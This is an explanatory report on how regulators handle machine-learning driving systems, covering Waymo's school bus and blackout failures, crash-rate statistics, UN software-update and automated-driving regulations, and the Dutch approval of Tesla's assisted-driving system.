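Waymo responded with an update that gives its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions with fewer requests to human workers. It also promised to revise its emergency plans and work more closely with the city. The update addresses the cause, but it removes a human check from some crossings. Whether that is safe depends on how often the workers had been catching real mistakes. They could also introduce mistakes, as the January incident in Austin shows.

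### Whether the blackout was emergent behaviour

Every Waymo car in San Francisco may have worked as its engineers intended. They had designed it to request guidance when unsure and wait for a response. A test of one car at one dark signal would have shown it crossing safely after a short delay. During the power cut, the fleet blocked junctions because so many cars requested guidance at once. This fits the definition of emergent behaviour, since nobody had specified or wanted it.

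Waymo could have foreseen this failure, even though it was emergent. Power cuts are an obvious risk in a city prone to earthquakes, and Waymo knew how many cars and remote workers it had. It could have estimated the delay on paper, or simulated the whole fleet sending help requests at once. But an engineer responsible only for how a car crosses a junction would have had little reason to do either.

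The two events also show why it is hard to correct such behaviour just by making cars more or less cautious. The school bus fault came from a feature meant to stop cars getting in the way, while in the blackout cars waited too long. Waymo needs to test separately that its cars wait for children and that they keep moving when traffic lights fail.

### What the crash rates measure

At the time of the school bus recall, Waymo claimed that its cars had 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, 91% fewer with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians (BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*). In a statement to Axios, its chief safety officer gave the pedestrian figure as "12 times fewer" (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The two figures agree, because a 92% reduction leaves about one-twelfth as many crashes.

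These figures cover 127 million miles without a human driver, up to September 2025. Waymo's researchers divide crashes by miles driven and compare that rate with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, which is based mainly on police records. They raise the benchmark for injury crashes to account for those not reported to police, and adjust it for where in each city the robotaxis drive. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, described the method in a 2025 journal article covering the first 56.7 million miles.

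This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver. The differences are too large to come from small errors in the benchmark. The average includes drunk drivers and old cars, though, so a careful driver in a modern car would be a tougher comparison. Deaths are also too rare to compare with much confidence. At the national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in only one or two deaths over that distance.

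The crash figures contain almost no information about the school bus fault. Waymo deployed the faulty release widely in mid-September, so at two million miles a week, that release accounts for only about 3% of the mileage. None of the violations caused a collision, so they would not have affected the crash rate even if they had continued for years.

A collision might not have changed Waymo's comparison with human drivers much either. Suppose human drivers would have had 25 serious crashes over some distance and Waymo had two, which is 92% fewer. If the fault then led to a third, in which a child was badly hurt, Waymo could still truthfully report 88% fewer, but that would not justify leaving the fault in place.

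A person taking a driving test would expect to fail for passing a stopped school bus, however well they drove otherwise. But Waymo's average crash rate does matter for deciding what to do until the fault is fixed. The district's demand would have taken the cars off Austin's roads for over eight hours a day, and some of their passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead, who crash more often. Waymo had a fair argument against the demand, but it could have considered narrower measures, such as avoiding streets where buses were picking up children or keeping a car still until the bus had left.

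### The rules before and after

No federal standard required Waymo to show, before either event, that its cars obeyed school bus signals or could cope with a blackout. States set most of the rules that applied.

| | Before the event | After it |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, Texas | Drivers must stay stopped for a school bus; cities may not regulate driverless cars | From the end of May 2026, operators carrying passengers also need state authorisation |
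| School buses, federal | NHTSA can investigate a defect and seek a recall | The same powers, now used to check the remedy |
| Blackout, California | Drivers must stop at a dark signal and go when safe; operators need state permits | From July 2026, police can send a company notices of traffic violations and order its cars out of an area |
| Blackout, federal | No standard for dark signals or for a fleet that blocks traffic | No new standard |

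To get authorisation in Texas, a company must certify in writing that its cars are capable of complying with traffic law, and supply a plan for emergency workers. The state did not have this authority in 2025. But Waymo could have signed such a certificate in good faith in early August 2025 and then released the faulty software anyway. Catching the fault before release would have required testing the new version around school buses.

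California passed its new rules in 2024, before the blackout. Until July 2026, police there could not write an ordinary ticket for a moving violation by a car with no driver. Another change is more relevant to a blackout. Officials can now send a company an emergency message marking out an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. This rule applies to the fleet as a whole, but it suits a fire or a shooting, where cars can go elsewhere, better than a power cut across a third of the city, where the stopped cars may be waiting for the same remote workers who would have to move them. To prepare for an outage that large, a regulator would need to ask for evidence, before a company expands, that its remote staff can handle requests from most of the fleet at once.

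## UN and EU approval of automated driving and software updates

Waymo and Tesla can send new driving software to their cars in the United States without showing it to a federal regulator first. In the European Union, type approval also covers any system that drives the car, and a separate UN rule governs later changes to the software. How well these rules protect people from machine learning failures depends on what authorities examine before sale and what happens after the first update.

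### How Regulation 156 handles an update

UN Regulation 156 applies to software updates of every kind, whether a workshop installs them or the car downloads them. It works in five steps:

1. An approval authority, or a technical service working for it, audits the maker's software update management system, meaning its procedures for recording, testing and delivering updates. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it sooner.
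2. The maker gives an identification number to the software behind each set of approved functions. The software that matters for approval under Regulation 171, for example, has its own number, which inspectors can compare with the maker's records.
3. Before each update, the maker assesses and records whether it affects an approval. It has to consider whether the update adds, alters or disables an approved function, whether the approval documents are still correct, and whether the original test results still cover the car.
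4. If the update affects an approval, the maker asks the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one, and changes the identification number. Otherwise it can release the update.
5. The maker tells users what a download is for, which functions it changes, how long it will take and what the car cannot do in the meantime.

The carmaker, like the maker of an FDA-cleared device, first judges for itself whether a change matters. But an authority has audited how it makes that judgement and can request the record for any update. The carmaker must also keep track of every software version in an approved system, including parts from suppliers. It is therefore less likely to miss a change made by a supplier than the maker of a medical chatbot whose foundation model runs on another company's servers.

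### Retrained weights with unchanged functions

Regulation 156 does not mention trained models. A carmaker that retrains its driving network has changed the software, so it must do the assessment in step 3. An authority will review the new network only if the carmaker concludes that the change affects an approval. The list of functions looks the same after retraining, since the car still keeps its lane, changes lanes and stops at red lights, and the approval documents may still be correct.

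The question about test results is the most likely to lead to a review, because the authority tested only the old network. A maker could reply that the original results still hold because it has rerun the tests itself and the new network passed. The regulation does not define how different a network has to be before that argument fails, and two makers could reasonably answer differently. The identification number has to change only when the approval does, so two cars with the same number could drive differently.

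The maker's own tests could easily miss a loss of performance. Suppose a network misses one cyclist in 1,000 at dusk, and a retrained version misses five. If the maker tests the retrained version on 1,000 recorded encounters and investigates when it sees four or more misses, it will catch the problem about 73% of the time. More than a quarter of such updates would get through, with no change in the car's functions or its number.

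The FDA's pre-approved change plans are stronger on updates because the regulator agrees in advance on the tests a new version must pass. Under Regulation 156, the authority audits the procedure for handling updates but does not set pass marks for each new model.

Tesla's version 15 would be a good test of the rule if the company brought it to Europe. It upgrades every part of the driving network, so it would be hard to argue that tests of the old network still covered the car.

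### Four rules for approving automation

| Rule | What it covers | Who watches the road | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver assistance | The driver | In force, with amendments binding since September 2025 |
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping, mainly on motorways | The car, until it asks the driver to take over | In force since January 2021 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles | The car | In force since 2022 |
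| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems in general | The car | Adopted in June 2026, not yet in force |

The dates for Regulations 157 and 171 come from United Nations treaty records and from a notice the United Nations (2025) sent to the countries concerned.

Regulation 157 contains some precise pass marks. One concerns another vehicle that cuts into the lane at a lower speed. If the difference in speed is v metres per second, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

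v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

provided that it could see the other vehicle moving sideways for long enough. The first term is the time needed for braking at 6 m/s². Losing a speed difference of v takes a distance of v²/(2 × 6), and dividing by v turns that into a time. The other 0.35 seconds allow for the system's reaction. At a difference of 10 m/s (36 km/h), the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of just under 12 metres. A tester can set this up on a track and get a clear pass or fail, but the result says little about fog, or about a pedestrian lying in the road.

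Pass marks become less useful as the system's job gets broader. Under the EU's 2022 regulation, which covers uses such as robotaxis in a defined area, the maker must choose an acceptable level of risk and justify it. The regulation gives one death per ten million hours of operation as a possible figure. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this figure through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. The regulation originally allowed approval only in small series, meaning 1,500 cars a year. A fleet of that size would have to drive day and night for more than two years, so the maker has to rely mostly on other evidence.

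### The UN regulation of 2026

Regulation 185 goes further in this direction. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the regulation covers cars, buses, vans and lorries with systems at Level 3 or above, which do all of the driving for at least part of a journey. The maker must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to UN session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation relies more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in use than on strict tests with pass marks.

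The UN's vehicle forum adopted the regulation on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026)). The United Nations (2026) formally notified the countries in the 1958 agreement on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027. UN News (2026) had wrongly expected this to happen about a month after adoption. The final text combines the main proposal with late changes, some of which concern data recording and what the car does when it can no longer drive safely (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)).

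A parallel global technical regulation sets similar requirements for countries that do not use type approval. The United States supported both texts and said it would seek public comment on the parallel one, but it has not yet made either binding on carmakers.

Authorities also need to agree on how to interpret the new rules. The guidance on what evidence to accept was still in draft in the summer of 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Agreement matters more here than for a braking test, because one authority might accept a safety case that another would reject, and countries generally recognise each other's approvals. Switzerland asked whether the new powers of approval authorities also applied in countries that receive an approval from elsewhere, and the British representative replied that only the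 authority that granted the approval has them. A weak assessment in one country could therefore affect many others.

The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called them the beginning of a framework, not a "definitive validation of this technology".

### What each check can catch

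The newer rules use four main checks. In a safety management audit, the authority examines how the maker finds and controls risks across the company. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sidley, 2026) describes the second check, the safety case, as a "structured, evidence-based argument" that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The third check is testing in simulation, on tracks and on public roads. After sale, the maker has to monitor its vehicles and report to the authority.

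Each of these checks is more relevant to some of the four machine learning failures than to others, though none is designed around them.

| Check | Distribution shift | Spurious correlation | Silent update | Emergent behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety management audit | Does the maker watch for changing conditions? | Helps only if the maker's procedures include looking for shortcuts | Does the maker classify and record its updates properly? | Does the maker search for unknown hazards? |
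| Safety case | Must define where and when the system can drive | Can overlook a shortcut nobody suspects | Becomes outdated unless the maker revises it | Covers interactions the maker has thought of |
| Track and road tests | Reveal problems in the conditions tested | Can expose a shortcut in an unfamiliar place | Apply to the version tested | May find surprises, but rarely uncommon ones |
| In-service reporting | Can reveal a decline in new conditions | Shows crashes, but not necessarily their cause | Can show a change after a release | Best chance of finding fleet effects |

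The rules give the most attention to distribution shift, because the maker has to define the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work. An authority can then test the system at the edges of that domain, for example at dusk in heavy rain. It can also test in towns where the maker has not, much like trying an X-ray model at a new hospital.

A network that has learned a shortcut may pass all four checks if the shortcut works in most places. For example, a network that moves the car forward when cars in the next lane move would behave well at nearly every junction. To expose the shortcut, a tester would have to make the cars in the next lane move while the test car's light stayed red, which is easy to arrange on a track.

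Problems that involve a whole fleet, such as Waymo's trouble in the San Francisco blackout, are harder to test for before sale because they may appear only when hundreds of cars are operating. An audit could still cover how the maker plans for them.

### What RDW examined before approving Tesla's system

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) its first European approval on 10 April 2026, covering software version 2026.3.6 (The Next Web, *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised*, 2026). The driver remains responsible, so the system came under Regulation 171 rather than the rules for automated driving.

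Tesla could not meet all of Regulation 171, so it used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, which allows an exemption for new technology if the maker shows at least an equivalent level of safety. Tesla's public summary of its evidence, *Article 39*, lists five requested exemptions. Two would let the car start manoeuvres itself, on motorways and on other roads, without asking the driver to hold the wheel if a camera can monitor the driver. The other three concern manoeuvres when the driver seems distracted, limits on sideways acceleration, and driving faster than the detected speed limit to match surrounding traffic.

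Tesla says it needs the exemptions because the system learned to drive by imitating people. It attributes good behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and keeping a safe distance, to "natural emergent properties" of this learning, and argues that such a network does not fit rules written for deterministic software. That may be true, but it strengthens the case for testing, because behaviour that nobody specified also has no specified limits.

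RDW examined the system for more than 18 months. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, more than 1,000 test runs by RDW, and data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe. The conditions included busy cities and extreme weather. RDW's data experts also checked how Tesla had collected and analysed its figures.

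Tesla reports no collisions caused by the system in 793,000 miles (1.28 million kilometres) of engineering tests in eight European countries. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as one collision per 425,000 kilometres. Someone who drives 12,000 kilometres a year would take 35 years to drive that far. The result is respectable, but the test drivers were probably more alert than the average owner. In six cities, Tesla also ran over 230,000 tests of single encounters, such as a crosswalk or a traffic light, without a safety-critical event. The cars drove fixed routes, so many tests repeated the same encounter.

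### The dispute over Tesla's figures

Tesla's largest data set covers nearly two billion miles in North America in 2025. Cars using the system had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that the comparison does not control for weather, light, congestion or the difficulty of the situation.

That omission could produce a large difference by itself. Imagine that every car, with or without the system, has one crash per million kilometres in good conditions and four in bad ones. If drivers do 95% of their assisted driving in good conditions but only 70% of their manual driving, the rates come out as

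- with the system: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.15 crashes per million kilometres
- without it: 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 4 = 1.90 crashes per million kilometres.

The system would appear to reduce crashes by 39% even though it had no effect on them. These numbers are invented, and Tesla partly avoids the problem by comparing crashes by type of road. But a gap near the lower end of Tesla's range could still be due entirely to when people choose to use the system.

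In June 2026, Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW and Swedish regulators statistics that independent researchers called misleading. Some of the researchers described the statistics as marketing (NL Times, *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process*, 2026). The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, 2026).

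RDW replied that it had not relied on Tesla's information alone. It compared European test cars using the system with recent European Teslas that did not have it. This was a better comparison than the American figures, particularly because RDW says the European and American software versions are not directly comparable. For the same reason, the American investigation into crashes in fog and glare does not show that the European version has the same fault. Poor visibility is still an obvious condition to test because of that investigation, but RDW has not published its results by weather or light.

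RDW has described the system more cautiously over time. When it announced the approval, it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because of its strict driver monitoring. In its June explanation, it said "at least as safe".

### Conditions and reports from the road

The approval requires the car to monitor the driver's eyes and check that their hands are free to take the wheel. If the driver keeps looking away, the system warns them and eventually locks them out for a time. Tesla must report safety-critical incidents and report regularly on performance (Electrek). The usual minimum is one performance report a year, but RDW has asked for monthly reports for now.

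According to RDW, nearly 40,000 cars in the Netherlands had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system by June "without any relevant incidents". This is better evidence than the engineering tests because ordinary owners were driving. These figures put the rate of relevant incidents below about one per eight million kilometres, though RDW does not define the term. By late November, RDW had still not needed to intervene, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026).

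Monthly reports will reveal a large change quickly, but not a moderate one. At about 12 million kilometres a month, a fault that causes one incident per five million kilometres would produce two or three incidents a month. If an update doubled the rate, RDW would expect about five. But even without an update, five or more would occur by chance in about one month out of ten. RDW would need several months of data, or data from other countries, to be confident that the update had increased the rate.

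### How RDW treated a later update

On 3 November 2026, RDW approved changes Tesla had requested (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Drivers could previously set the system to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, which meant 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. The update cuts this margin to 10%, or 55 km/h in the same zone, and resets it to zero each time the car starts. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so a car needs almost twice the distance to brake from 75 km/h as from 55 km/h.

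According to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), RDW found that the changes would not harm the car's driving or have unexpected effects. It did not amend the approval document, because the original conditions still applied, and it informed the nine other countries that had accepted its approval.

This is how the process should work, but the update was easy to judge because it tightened a limit and changed a name, and anyone can check both from the driver's seat. This case does not show how RDW would treat a retrained network that has the same functions and settings as before.

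### How other countries reacted

An approval under Article 39 is at first valid only in the country that grants it. Other EU countries may accept it for their own roads, and member countries can vote to authorise it across the Union. Denmark was the fourth country to accept the system (Auto Bild's *Teslas dürfen hochautomatisiert Dänemark durchfahren*), and Latvia became the tenth in October. Approval across the Union needs the support of at least 15 countries with 65% of its population. The vote could take place on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

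The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, wrote to RDW within a week of the Dutch approval. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC objected to hands-off driving and to manoeuvres the car starts itself, and argued that the system seemed to go beyond even the next planned version of Regulation 171.

Tesla renamed its Full Self-Driving system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after Germany called the original name misleading (Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). Germany had also made the 10% speed margin a condition of its support. Sweden, France and Croatia raised similar concerns about speed, though Croatia later accepted the system. Italy supports approval across the Union but has not accepted the system on its own roads.

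The other countries therefore acted as a second check and secured a change to a dangerous setting that RDW had allowed. They had this influence because Tesla needed their votes. Once a system has an ordinary approval under a UN regulation, other countries must normally accept it, so its maker has less reason to negotiate with them.

Outsiders have little chance to act as a check. RDW cannot publish everything because makers share commercially sensitive information with it, and the committee that will vote on Tesla's system discusses it in confidence. Tesla has published unusually detailed evidence, but it chose what to include. In the United States, NHTSA has made public a good deal about how Tesla's software fails in its investigation files, though only after the crashes.

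### Why most of the AI Act does not apply to vehicles

The EU's type-approval laws for vehicles are listed in Section B of Annex I to the AI Act, so vehicle makers do not have to meet the Act's high-risk duties directly. Instead, the Act added a sentence to those laws requiring the Commission to take some of the Act's requirements into account when it adopts certain further rules on AI safety components. These requirements cover risk management, data governance, documentation, logs, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness, but not monitoring after sale or agreements with suppliers.

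No vehicle act appears to have done this so far. The EU's regulation on fully automated vehicles dates from 2022, two years before the AI Act. The duty did not apply when the UN forum wrote Regulation 185, because that is a UN text, but it could apply if the Commission adds the regulation to the EU's list of binding vehicle requirements. As worded, the duty would not cover the decision on Tesla's system, because an Article 39 authorisation is a different kind of act.

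There are good reasons for this arrangement. A vehicle authority tests the product before sale, whereas the AI Act lets the makers of many other high-risk systems assess their own products. Regulation 156 already makes carmakers classify and record every software update. Shared UN rules also let a maker use one approval in many countries, and extra European duties could undermine that benefit. Driving systems also need requirements about stopping distances and takeover times, which a general law on AI cannot set.

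The case against it is strongest on training data. Vehicle authorities mostly judge how a car behaves, and a limited set of tests can omit the same people the training data left out. If a network recognises wheelchair users less reliably than other pedestrians, tests with standard dummies will not show it. The AI Act would require the maker to check whether its data represent the people its cars will meet. A vehicle authority could ask about this when reviewing a safety case, but the current rules for driver assistance, which cover far more cars, give it less reason to.

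Nobody has to show that the vehicle rules make up for this gap. The test of equivalent protection in Article 2(13) does not apply to vehicles, and the duty to take the AI Act into account has no deadline. If the EU set a deadline, as it did for machinery, there would still be a single approval process, but the Commission would have to decide what carmakers must show about their data.
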